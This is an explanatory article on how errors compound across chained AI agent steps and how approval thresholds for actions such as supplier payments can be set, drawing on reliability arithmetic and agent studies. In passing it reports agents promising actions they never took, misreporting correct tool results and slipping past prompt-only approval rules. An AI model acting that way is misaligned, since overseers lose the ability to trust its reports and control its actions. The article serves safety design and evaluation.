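# Error propagation in chained AI agent actions, and the thresholds at which those actions need approval

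## What are chained agent actions and approval thresholds?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop, where each action depends on the results of earlier ones. The tools are ordinary software, such as a search engine, a customer database, or a company's payment system. A step is one action together with its result, and a run is one complete attempt at a task. Error propagation occurs when a wrong step makes later steps or the final result wrong. For example, an agent that misreads an account number on an invoice and then sends money to that account has made one mistake, but both steps are wrong, and the second costs money.

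An approval threshold is a limit on what an agent may do alone. For example, a company might let its agent pay bills of up to $2,000 but require a person to review anything larger. The right limit depends partly on how often the agent's payments are wrong. If 1 payment in 100 is wrong and the money can't be recovered, a $2,000 payment has an expected loss of $20. If an earlier error in the run raises that chance to 5 in 100, a $400 payment has the same expected loss. The threshold should therefore be lower after an earlier error, and one that ignores earlier steps will be too high in the runs that have gone wrong.

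### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software. A program around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt containing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model then produces either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as running a command. If it requests a tool call, the harness carries it out, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final message. A single user request can set off hundreds of tool calls.

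Each new prompt in Codex normally contains the whole of the previous one, so a wrong result from the second call is still there, word for word, at the twentieth. When the text grows too long for the model, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items representing the conversation so far. This could well preserve a mistaken figure but remove the evidence against it.

An agent treats the results of its actions as true mostly because it has nothing else to go on. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, model the loop as a control system in which the agent never has access to the full state of the world. It receives a partial observation at each step and computes its memory from its previous memory, the new observation, its own previous reasoning and the feedback from its last action. A wrong value in any of these goes into the new memory, and the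 agent bases its next action on that memory. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* says agents should get "ground truth" from their environment at each step, including from tool results. This correctly describes the role of tool results, but tools sometimes return wrong ones.

Agents also rely on tools when they do not need them. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models with a web search, a second language model that summarised documents, and a program that ran code. They changed only the part of each tool's real result that bore on the answer, for instance by replacing the current German chancellor's name with a former chancellor's. When the substitutions were plausible, the agents repeated the false content in their final answers in 68.0% of cases for search, 40.1% for summaries and 35.5% for code. Some of this reliance is reasonable,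 since people give an agent a search tool to supply what the model does not know. But even on questions that a model had answered correctly without any tool, false content from a corrupted search result ended up in the final answer 56.4% of the time. In some reasoning traces, the agent questioned the result and wrote down the correct value, but then gave the user the wrong one.

Yang and colleagues planted these errors themselves, so their rates describe what happens after a tool returns a wrong result and don't measure how often tools do so in ordinary use. Adoption fell to 12.6% when the false answers were unrelated to the question, as when search results named "11" as the chancellor. Larger models in the test generally adopted fewer false results, though not with every tool, and four frontier models that Yang and colleagues tried on search, including Claude Opus 4.8, still adopted roughly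 half. *When the Tool Decides* (2026) reports the opposite trend for a different kind of tool, a graph neural network, which classifies items partly by their links to other items. The stronger the language model, the more completely it adopted that tool's output.

### An invented example: paying a supplier

Suppose a company has an agent that pays its suppliers. All figures in this example are invented. A packaging supplier emails a $12,000 invoice with a note that it has changed banks. The agent handles the invoice in six steps.

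| Step | Action | Kind | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the invoice | Read | Nothing to undo |
| 2 | Match it to a purchase order, the company's own record of what it ordered | Read | Nothing to undo |
| 3 | Look up the supplier in the company's records | Read | Nothing to undo |
| 4 | Update the supplier's bank details | Write | Yes, if the old details are on file and no payment has used the new ones |
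| 5 | Pay | Write | Only until the bank sends the money |
| 6 | Email a confirmation | Communicate | No; the company can only send a correction |

The labels in the third column come from *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026), which sorts an agent's actions into reads (which retrieve information), writes (which change something outside the model) and communications. In the example, the model chooses each call, so it may repeat or skip a step. A company could instead fix these six steps in code and call a model only inside each one. Anthropic calls that arrangement a workflow and reserves "agent" for systems in which the model directs the process.

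An action is reversible when someone can fully undo its effects within a stated time and at a stated cost. Step 4 alone is easy to reverse, because a clerk who notices the new account number can restore the old one and the company loses nothing. Once step 5 has sent money to the new account, restoring the old number corrects the record but doesn't recover the money. If the company's bank sends all payments in one batch at 5 p.m., a clerk can cancel the payment until then. After that, the company has to ask the recipient to return the money, and a fraudster will refuse. The reads change nothing, though a read can lead to something irreversible if the agent later puts what it read into a message to an outsider.

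An agent can also make the same payment twice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) deals with tool calls that take effect even though the agent receives an error or a timeout. Trying again after an error message is usually sensible, but if the payment system sends the $12,000 and then fails to confirm it, an agent that tries again pays twice.

### Errors, failures and harms

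People use "error" to mean wrong steps, failed tasks and actual damage, and approval rules make little sense unless they distinguish these. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. It defines an error as the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault as the cause of an error. The paper also notes that many errors never reach the outside of the system and so never cause a failure.

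For example, the invoice agent might search the supplier records under a misspelt name, find nothing, and try again with the right spelling. One step was wrong, but the run still succeeds. If the agent finds no purchase order and stops, the task fails, and the likely damage is a late payment.

If the invoice is a forgery, the agent can still read it accurately, match it to a real purchase order, find the real supplier, replace the supplier's bank details with the forger's, pay $12,000 and email a confirmation. Every call returns a success message, and the loop ends as usual with a message that the work is done. A company that counts a run as successful whenever the invoice shows as paid would count this one. Under the 2004 definitions, a service can fail because it departs from its specification or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. This case is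 the second kind of failure, because "the invoice shows as paid" is a poor description of what the company wanted.

Cao and colleagues tried to measure how often agents finish a task improperly. They used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and a retailer that scores a run mainly by whether it ends in the right state. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each task and had a language model check the transcripts for violations such as broken rules, invented facts and ignored requests. Between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark scored as successes contained at least one violation, depending on the model and the setting. They call these runs "corrupt successes".

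Some of the violations can cost money. Mistral-Large-3 miscalculated refunds, and GPT-5 sometimes promised a customer an action and then never made the call to carry it out. In other cases, the agent misstated a policy but the customer still got the right outcome, so perhaps no harm was done. The range therefore counts improper runs, and presumably fewer were harmful. GPT-5, one of the models under test, was also the judge. Cao and colleagues checked all 131 airline cases by hand and confirmed at least about 94% for each model. This suggests that false alarms were uncommon, but it can't show how many violations the judge missed.

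### Gates, thresholds and tiers

An approval gate is a point at which an action waits until a person or a separate checker allows it. The threshold is the value of a stated measure, such as an amount of money, above which an action must pass through the gate. To avoid writing a separate rule for every action, companies group actions into tiers and apply one approval rule to each tier.

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of the software that surrounds language models, describes three common ways to involve a person in an agent's actions. The agent can ask for approval before a consequential action, or it can act and then show the result for inspection. It can also run alone until a warning sign appears, such as sensitive data, an irreversible operation or low confidence, and then hand the decision to a person, which is called escalation.

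A rule built from these pieces usually has one of four outcomes for each action: the agent acts, acts and notifies someone, waits for approval, or is refused. The invented company might let payments under $500 go through, allow those between $500 and $2,000 but notify the accounts team, and hold larger ones for a clerk to approve. It might refuse any payment to a country where it has no suppliers.

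Having an agent act and then notify a person is a safeguard only while the action can still be reversed. If a payment leaves at 5 p.m., a notice at noon gives the clerk five hours to cancel it, but a notice at 6 p.m. comes too late to prevent the loss.

A dollar threshold also misses the update to the bank details in step 4, which moves no money but determines where the $12,000 goes. The gate at step 5 will hold the payment for approval, but the clerk will see a familiar supplier, a genuine purchase order and the right amount, and may approve it. Approval rules therefore need measures other than money, chiefly how sensitive the data is and whether the action affects people outside the organisation.

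### Permission and approval

OpenAI's documentation for Codex describes separate settings for permission and approval. The sandbox mode determines what the agent can technically do, such as where it can write files and whether it can use the network, which is blocked by default. The approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask before acting.

In the invoice company, the agent's permission is a login to the payment system that works for any amount. The approval rule is that payments over $2,000 wait for a clerk. If that rule is only a sentence in the agent's prompt, one misreading is enough to let a larger payment through without approval, because the login still works. If the payment system itself holds every payment over $2,000 until a clerk releases it, the agent cannot bypass the rule by accident. Sometimes it is better to remove the permission, since an agent that cannot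 change bank details needs no rule about when to ask before changing them.

In real products, the boundary between the two is not always clear. Bolin points out that the Codex sandbox covers only the command-line tool that Codex provides, and that tools from other providers have to enforce their own limits. An approval can also become a standing permission. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, a user can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session. If a clerk had approved the whole session when making a genuine change of bank details at nine o'clock, the forged change at eleven would have gone through without another approval.

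### Two older ideas

The arithmetic of chained steps comes from rocketry. *A brief history of reliability* (Høyland and Rausand, 1994) traces it to the German V-1 missile of the Second World War. By post-war accounts, the first ten missiles all failed despite careful work on the parts, and Robert Lusser, who was assigned to analyse the system, derived a rule for parts in series. If a system works only when every part works, its reliability is the product of the parts' reliabilities, so a missile made of many reliable parts can still be unreliable. By the mid-1950s Lusser headed the reliability section at Redstone Arsenal, Wernher von Braun's rocket centre in Alabama, and the rule is popularly known as Lusser's law (The American Spectator, *Lusser's Law*). Høyland and Rausand add that the rule holds only under special assumptions. Agents fit these assumptions poorly, because an agent can retry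 a step and one wrong step changes the odds for the next.

Approval thresholds come from company rules on how much each person may commit the firm to spend. A buyer might be able to approve up to $1,000, a department head up to $25,000, and a director anything beyond that, with two signatures for the largest sums. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers, applies much of this to agents. Its worked example is an expense claim that waits up to seven days for a decision, with sample code for a reminder after four hours, escalation to a manager after a day, and several approvers for sensitive matters. The example doesn't set an amount below which claims go through without review, so the company has to choose one. Its existing signing limits are the obvious place to start, but they apply to named people who answer for what they sign and whose judgement the firm has had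 time to observe, and a new agent has neither that accountability nor that track record.

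## How do small error rates add up over many steps?

Suppose each of the invoice agent's six steps has a 2% chance of going wrong. The chance that all six go right is 0.98⁶, or 88.6%, so about 11 invoices in 100 will have at least one wrong step. Lusser's rule applies the same calculation to missile parts. Over 100 steps, the agent would get everything right only 13% of the time.

### The product rule

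If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step doesn't change the odds at any other, then it gets two steps right with probability p × p and n steps right with probability pⁿ. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a shortcut for an error rate of ε per step. The success rate is at most e^(−εn), and very close to that when ε is small. For a 2% error rate over 100 steps, the shortcut gives 13.5%, and the exact figure is 13.3%.

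If an agent completes each step correctly with probability p, the number of steps n it can complete at a chosen success rate s is given by pⁿ = s, so n = ln(s) / ln(p). At 98% accuracy per step, the agent can complete about 34 steps with a 50% chance of success, but only about 11 with an 80% chance.

| Accuracy per step | Success over 6 steps | Success over 100 steps | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
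|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 53.1% | 0.003% | 7 | 2 |
| 95% | 73.5% | 0.6% | 14 | 4 |
| 98% | 88.6% | 13.3% | 34 | 11 |
| 99% | 94.1% | 36.6% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.5% | 97.0% | 60.6% | 138 | 45 |
| 99.9% | 99.4% | 90.5% | 693 | 223 |

At any given per-step accuracy, requiring 80% success instead of 50% cuts the length of task an agent can complete by about two-thirds. A company using an agent to pay invoices will want a success rate much higher than 80%, but an agent with 98% per-step accuracy can't reach 99% success even on a one-step task.

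### Small gains near 100%

Raising an agent's per-step accuracy from 80% to 81% adds about a fifth of a step to the length it can complete at 50% success, while raising it from 98% to 99% adds 35 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) opens with this argument. When accuracy is high, the length at 50% success is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. The extra length from a small gain in accuracy grows with 1/(1 − p)², where p is the per-step accuracy. A gain of a tenth of a percentage point adds under 2 steps at 98% accuracy and about 7 at 99%.

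Sinha and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from the product rule, which people usually cite as a reason for pessimism. They borrow their assumptions from a 2023 slide deck by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, which includes a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". To complete 32 steps half the time, a model needs 97.9% accuracy on each step, rising to 98.9% for 64 steps and 99.5% for 128. These gains look like a plateau on a test made of single steps, even though each one doubles the length of task the model can complete half the time.

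The same sensitivity makes predictions about long tasks unreliable. Over 200 logged steps, an agent with 98% accuracy makes four errors on average, and one with 99% accuracy makes two. That difference could easily be due to chance, but it doubles the predicted length of task an agent can complete at a given success rate.

### Recovery

Agents sometimes notice and fix their errors before they matter. If p is the accuracy per step and r is the share of errors fixed this way, the effective error rate is (1 − p)(1 − r). With 98% accuracy and r at 75%, the error rate falls from 2% to 0.5%, and the chance of success drops to 50% after about 138 steps instead of 34. Raising accuracy to 99.5% with no repairs would have the same effect.

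Whether an error counts towards r depends on when the agent corrects it. If the invoice agent misreads the account number in step 1 and corrects it in step 3, the error counts. It doesn't count if the agent notices only in step 6, after the payment.

Published recovery rates are mostly below 75%. In *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026), agents operating desktop software and websites recovered from 725 of 1,403 errors, or 52%, often within a few steps. The rate was 55% on the desktop benchmark, ranging from 46% to 66% across three models, and 33% on the web benchmark. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports a rate of only 19% for Qwen3-8B, a small model, on tests of customer service and tool use. An agent with a 2% error rate would have a 50% chance of success on tasks of about 77 steps if it recovered from 55% of its errors, 51 steps at 33%, and 42 steps at 19%.

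Even these rates may be too high to use for approval decisions. Duan and colleagues count an error as recovered if the agent resolves it at any point in the recorded run. They also count harmless errors, such as switching back and forth between two product pages without learning anything new. Agents probably repair a smaller share of errors before a payment goes out.

A more accurate model may correct a smaller share of its errors. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes a comparison of three older models that tried to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. GPT-3.5, which was 66% accurate, corrected 26.8% of its errors, while the strongest model, which was 94% accurate, corrected 16.7%. Perhaps a stronger model's errors are harder to spot. Even so, only about 5% of the strongest model's answers were wrong after correction, compared with 25% for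 GPT-3.5.

Some errors give no sign that anything is wrong. In *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026), a single agent carried out 30 simulation runs, of which 17 passed. Only one of the 13 failures was "loud", meaning it gave a result such as a physically impossible value, and the other 12 were silent. A wrong but valid account number is also a silent error, since the payment system will accept it. An outside check, such as a phone call to the supplier, can raise r where the agent's own review can't.

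### A chain with three states

A single value of r leaves out how long repairs take. A Markov chain can include this. It is a model in which a run is always in one of a few states, and the odds of the next state depend only on the current one. Take an invented agent with these odds at each step:

| State now | On track next | Wrong but repairable next | Failed next |
|---|---|---|---|
| On track | 98% | 2% | 0% |
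| Wrong but repairable | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Failed | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A repair is three times as likely as a failure, so given enough time the agent repairs 75% of its errors. But it repairs only 30% within one step and 48% within two. The delay matters for the invoice agent because it pays at step 5. After four steps, the chain gives a 94.9% chance that the run is on track, a 4.2% chance that it is wrong but repairable, and a 0.9% chance that it has failed. If the agent pays at that point and the company can't get the money back, the repairable errors become failures too.

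So 5.1% of payments rest on an error, while the simple formula with r at 75% gives 2.0%. If the company accepts an expected loss of $20 per payment, as in the earlier example, and every such error loses the whole payment, the approval threshold would be near $1,000 using the simple formula and near $390 using the chain. An agent that is good at fixing its mistakes may still need a low threshold if it pays before it has time to fix them.

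Tran-Truong and Le's *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits chains like this to records of agents' runs. Its general version has any number of temporary states and two permanent ones, success and failure. The probabilities of moving among the temporary states form a matrix Q, and the matrix (I − Q)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix, gives the average number of steps a run spends in each temporary state before it ends. The invented agent, which has no success state because its task never finishes, spends an average of 200 steps on track and 10 in the wrong but repairable state. It lasts 210 steps on average before it fails, compared with 50 if every error were fatal.

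*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also uses a three-state model with illustrative numbers, and concludes that survival over long runs depends mainly on the recovery rate, but this conclusion depends on the numbers chosen. In the chain above, halving the error rate raises the average life from 210 steps to 410, while doubling the chance of repair to 60% raises it to 360.

Whether real agents behave like Markov chains is an open question. Tran-Truong and Le tested their method on artificial runs they generated from known chains, and the fitted success curves came within about 5 percentage points of the held-out data. This shows that the method can recover a chain when there is one. They also generated runs in which the odds depended on the last two states. A test based only on the length of successful runs missed this dependence in all 15 sets of runs, but a second test, which compared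 one-step and two-step memory directly, detected it in all 15. A company that fits such a chain to its own logs should therefore run both tests before relying on the result.

### What the product rule assumes

The rule pⁿ makes four assumptions, and real agents break all of them to some degree.

| Assumption | How it breaks | Success rate compared with pⁿ |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are independent | Errors cluster in certain runs | Higher |
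| | Errors are spread unusually evenly across runs | Lower |
| All steps are equally hard | A few steps cause most of the errors | Slightly lower, for the same average accuracy |
| Every step is necessary | A run can succeed despite a wrong step | Higher |
| The agent repairs nothing | It fixes some of its errors | Higher, unless its repairs cause new errors |

Clustering can have a very large effect. Suppose half of the company's invoices are clean and the agent never makes mistakes on them, while the other half are poor scans on which it gets 96% of steps right. Its average accuracy is still 98%, so the rule predicts a 13% success rate over 100 steps. The agent would actually succeed about 51% of the time, because it would always succeed on the clean invoices and almost never on the poor scans.

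The product rule can be off by much less over six steps. If each step is wrong in 2% of runs, the share of runs with no error must lie between 88%, when no run has more than one error, and 98%, when all the errors fall in the same runs. The product rule gives 88.6%, close to the worst case, so it is a fairly safe estimate for a short task like paying an invoice, as long as the 2% is right.

*Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) claims the opposite, that assuming independent errors gives an upper bound on success, because an error that makes the next step harder can only reduce success. This is mistaken if success requires every step to be right, because the run fails at the first error and later errors don't change the result. The claim makes more sense for agents that can recover, since an agent that keeps making new mistakes is less likely to repair an earlier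 one.

Even when the steps aren't independent, the chance that all of them are right is exactly the chance that step 1 is right, times the chance that step 2 is right given that step 1 was, and so on. But a company can't get these conditional rates by testing each step separately on clean inputs. The rates may also change during a run, and Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy fell over long runs in their experiments.

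*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) is the best direct test of the rule. It tested 19 models on tasks that involved calling simulated business software, both singly and in chains of up to 20. Multiplying the single-task pass rates predicted that 41.4% of the 20-task chains would succeed, but 74.4% did. For GPT-5.5, the prediction was about 35% and the actual rate was 72.7%.

These figures leave out chains that no model ever passed, and including them lowers the pass rate to 61%. Even so, the rule seems to have been much too pessimistic. Wan and colleagues give two reasons. First, an agent that can do one task in a chain can usually do the others, so successes cluster. Second, the grader checks only the final result and the earlier tasks that the chain depends on, so an agent can pass despite skipping or failing some of the others. The experiment can't show how much each reason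 contributes. The second reason applies less to the invoice agent, because a mistake in any of its first four steps can send money to the wrong place.

In 77% of the failed runs, the agent put the software into the correct final state but then failed to report the answer properly. A company that saw only a single average error rate would have had no reason to concentrate its checks on the final report.

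### Arithmetic and evidence

Tables of pⁿ appear in many papers about agents. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Six Sigma Agent*, a paper from the AI company Lyzr, that a model with 99% accuracy per step succeeds 90.4% of the time over 10 steps, 36.6% over 100 and 0.004% over 1,000. They use these figures to argue for having several models vote on each step. Like the table at the start of this section, the figures depend on the assumptions behind pⁿ, and nobody ran an agent for 1,000 steps to get the last one.

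A success rate close to pⁿ is weak evidence for the rule if p is a guess. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* assumes a 5% error rate and predicts about 60% success on one block-stacking puzzle. The model scored 75%, which the paper treats as consistent with the prediction on the grounds that the true error rate must have been lower. An error rate of about 2.8% would fit, but one can find an error rate to fit any single score.

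*Less Is More* (Narasimhan, 2026) compared ways of using a language model to answer questions about program code, such as how a user's input reaches a database. In one, the model filled in a structured form, and ordinary software turned the form into a query. In another, the model worked as an agent and chose its own tool calls. With Qwen 2.5 72B, the largest model that completed both tests, the form gave the right result in 58.3% of trials and the agent in 25.0%.

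The agent took 4.8 steps on average, and Narasimhan notes that an assumed 90% accuracy per step would give roughly 59% success. A 25% success rate over 4.8 steps would require about 75% accuracy per step, but the study did not measure per-step accuracy. The agent also ran out of its ten permitted steps in 8 of 60 trials and sometimes misreported correct results from tools. The strict comparison of its text answers may have rejected some good ones, since a looser comparison raised its score to 35.0%.

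Two smaller models took only about three steps on average but were no more reliable. They scored 15%, often because they answered before gathering enough information. Narasimhan describes the compounding explanation as "structural rather than experimentally isolated". To isolate it, an experiment would have to measure accuracy at each step and vary the number of steps while keeping the model and the difficulty of the steps the same.

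## Does an agent fail at a constant rate during a long task?

The product rule treats every step as equally likely to fail. If real agents behaved this way, a company could measure an agent's success rate on tasks of one length and calculate it for any other. Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same data about whether agents do. The disagreement matters most at the very high success rates that payments require.

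The dispute is about the hazard rate, the chance that an agent fails in the next stretch of a task, given that it hasn't failed so far. If the hazard rate is constant, the hundredth minute of a task is as risky as the first. If it declines, an agent that has completed the early part of a task without failing is less likely to fail in the next minute than it was at the start. If it rises, the risk is greatest near the end, when the invoice agent makes its payment.

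Most of the evidence comes from METR, a research non-profit that tests agents mainly on software tasks. METR measures a task's length by how long skilled people take to complete it, and has agents attempt the same task. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

### Constant hazard and half-life

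Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, argued that METR's results fit a constant failure rate for each minute a human would need to do the task. Each agent would then have a half-life equal to its 50% horizon, and doubling the length of a task would square the success rate. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks.

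Under this model, the 50% horizon determines all the others. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon, as under the product rule. The best agent in METR's data at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the predicted ratio, given how noisy the measurements were.

The product rule gives a constant hazard if the number of steps in a task is proportional to the time a human takes to do it. Ord therefore took the fit as indirect evidence that agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes.

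People did not fit the same pattern. They completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours. A constant hazard would then imply a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but they completed more than 20% of tasks of that length. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also noted that averaging people of different ability could produce the same result.

### The case for a declining hazard

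In February 2026, Ord gave up the constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* because of a new analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last before they fail. Under this curve, the chance of completing a task of length t is exp(−(t/s)^a), where s sets the time scale and the shape a sets how the hazard changes. The hazard is constant if a is 1, declines if a is below 1 and rises if a is above 1. Hamilton estimated a at between about 0.6 and 0.9 for leading agents and about 0.37 for people.

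With a shape of 0.6, the hazard ten hours into a task is about 40% of the hazard one hour in. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would complete about 35% of two-hour tasks, compared with 25% under a constant hazard. But it would do worse on short tasks, and its 80% horizon would be 9 minutes instead of 19.

Ord was convinced because the shape parameter was significantly below 1 for every agent. A better fit alone would not have been enough, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as the simpler one.

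### Why a mixture of tasks looks the same

METR's curve compares success on short tasks with success on different, longer ones. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that this comparison can't reveal how an agent's failure rate changes during a single task.

Suppose half of the tasks at every length are easy for an agent and half are hard. The agent has a half-life of four hours on the easy tasks and 30 minutes on the hard ones, so its hazard is constant during each task.

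| Length of task | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average success | Fall in the average over the last hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 84% | 25% | 55% | 45% |
| 2 hours | 71% | 6% | 38% | 29% |
| 3 hours | 59% | 2% | 31% | 21% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 0.4% | 25% | 17% |

Each extra hour cuts the agent's success rate by 16% on easy tasks and 75% on hard ones. The average success rate falls by 45% in the first hour but only 17% in the fourth, because by then nearly all the agent's successes are on easy tasks. The agent doesn't get safer as any given task goes on, but someone who saw only the average would think it does.

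Even when each task has a constant hazard, the combined results can look as if the hazard falls sharply over time. Zhao simulated such tasks and fitted a Weibull curve to the results, where a shape below 1 means a falling hazard. The shape was 0.53, which is lower than Hamilton's estimates for leading agents.

Zhao also proves a general result for the curve METR fits, 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. If β is 1 or less (equivalently, if the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon), a mixture of tasks with constant hazards can produce exactly this curve, and so can a mixture of tasks with rising hazards. Ord had raised the possibility of mixtures in a footnote to his 2025 paper, and Hamilton's fits could not rule it out.

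### Running the same task more than once

Running the same task repeatedly helps because its difficulty stays fixed. The usual measure is pass^k, the probability that all k runs succeed. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites a τ-bench result in which GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of retail tasks in a single run, but only 25% when all eight runs had to succeed. If it had had a 61% chance on every task, and the runs were independent, the second figure would have been 2%. Some tasks were evidently much easier for GPT-4o than others.

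The agent in the table completes 38% of two-hour tasks on a single run and succeeds twice in a row on 25% of them. If the tasks were all equally hard, the second figure would be 15%. It is higher because the agent succeeds twice on half of the easy tasks and on almost none of the hard ones. The agent also completes 25% of four-hour tasks on a single run. The two 25% figures match because, when the hazard is constant within each task, completing a two-hour task twice is exactly as hard as completing a four-hour task once.

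Zhao's test for a constant hazard compares two task lengths. The longer length is chosen so that an agent is as likely to succeed in one attempt at it as in two out of two attempts at the shorter length. If the longer length is double the shorter, the hazard is constant. If it is less than double, the hazard rises, because the later part of a long task must be riskier than the earlier part. If it is more than double, the hazard declines.

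Zhao applied the test to two sets of METR's data on individual runs, TH1.0 and TH1.1. No agent's 95% interval lay entirely on the declining side, so the test did not show a declining hazard for any agent, though the hazard may still decline for some. For the five strongest agents in TH1.0, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the interval lay entirely on the rising side. The best estimates put the second length at 1.18 to 1.35 times the first, well short of double.

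The results from TH1.1 were weaker. When Zhao compared only runs that METR had started at different times, the intervals for three of five leading agents included only rising failure rates. When Zhao excluded tasks whose human completion times were estimated rather than measured, this was true for none of ten agents.

An analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, which Zhao cites, supports the same conclusion. It found that 50% horizons were about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter when four runs all had to succeed, whereas a constant hazard in Zhao's model would make them four times shorter.

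These conclusions depend on assumptions that the data can't confirm. The runs of a task must be independent once its difficulty is taken into account. If a server fault makes several runs fail together, their results will agree more often than independent runs would, and the hazard will appear to rise. This is why Zhao also compared runs from different batches. The mix of easy and hard tasks must also be the same at every length, and METR's curve must describe the average success rate well.

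The hardest assumption to defend is that a four-hour task behaves like a two-hour task extended by two hours. METR never tested the same task at two lengths. The hazard may not rise during a task, and a task's difficulty for an agent may instead grow faster than the time people need for it. Zhao accepts that the data fit either explanation, and suggests cutting the same task off at several lengths and running each version repeatedly.

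### Human time and difficulty

Independent evidence suggests that the time a task takes a human is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 26 AI models' results on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes. An AI model could therefore move from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

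In that flat stretch, success hardly falls as tasks get longer, so the hazard per human-minute looks very low regardless of what happens within each task. The human times are also uncertain, because METR had no valid timing for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

How much performance drops on longer tasks also depends on the type of work. Khanal and colleagues ran ten open-weight models 23,392 times in total on 396 tasks, which would take a human from under 5 minutes to over 2 hours. They gave partial credit for completed subtasks. Between the shortest and longest tasks, the average score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 for software, from 0.80 to 0.63 for web research, and only from 0.74 to 0.71 for document processing.

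The likely reason is that tasks that take a person the same amount of time can require different numbers of steps. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need four to eight tool calls, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. Reading and matching invoices is closer to document work, so a failure rate per human-minute from METR's software tasks could be badly wrong for the invoice agent.

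Khanal and colleagues also claim that success falls faster than a constant hazard predicts. One of their examples is Qwen3 30B, which completed 75.8% of the short tasks. They treat the 30-to-120-minute tasks as four times as long and so predict 33% success, but it completed only 22.2%. However, eight of the ten models did better than the same calculation predicts. The factor of four is also a rough guess, and each length group contains different tasks, so the comparison can't separate a changing hazard from a changing mix of tasks.

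They also found that GLM-4.5 Air failed before finishing the first subtask in 1% of runs on short tasks and 25% of runs on the longest. This suggests that the long tasks were harder from the start, not just short tasks with more steps added, though their first subtasks may also have been bigger.

### Experiments that score every step

Scoring each step separately avoids the problem of comparing different tasks, but so far researchers have mostly done it with artificial tasks. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, was nearly perfect on the first turn, but its chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns.

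Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model had added the new number correctly to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Accuracy on this measure also fell over time. The cause could have been the growing length of the text or the model's own mistakes in it. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a set containing a chosen share of wrong ones, and measured its accuracy on turn 100.

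With a fully correct history, the smaller models were still less accurate on turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect. But when the history contained errors, even these large models became less accurate, and their accuracy fell further as the share of errors grew. Sinha and colleagues use the term self-conditioning for this tendency of a model to make more mistakes when its history contains its own earlier ones. They suggest that it happens because models are trained to predict likely continuations of a text, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more.

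Reasoning before answering removed the effect in Qwen3 models, which were then as accurate on turn 100 with an entirely wrong history as with a correct one. Deleting old turns also helped the other models, though this works only if the agent doesn't need those turns. Asking models to check their earlier answers gave mixed results, partly because they made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

Self-conditioning alone doesn't make the hazard rise, because the hazard is the rate of first failure and self-conditioning begins only after an error. It matters for agents that could still have recovered from that error.

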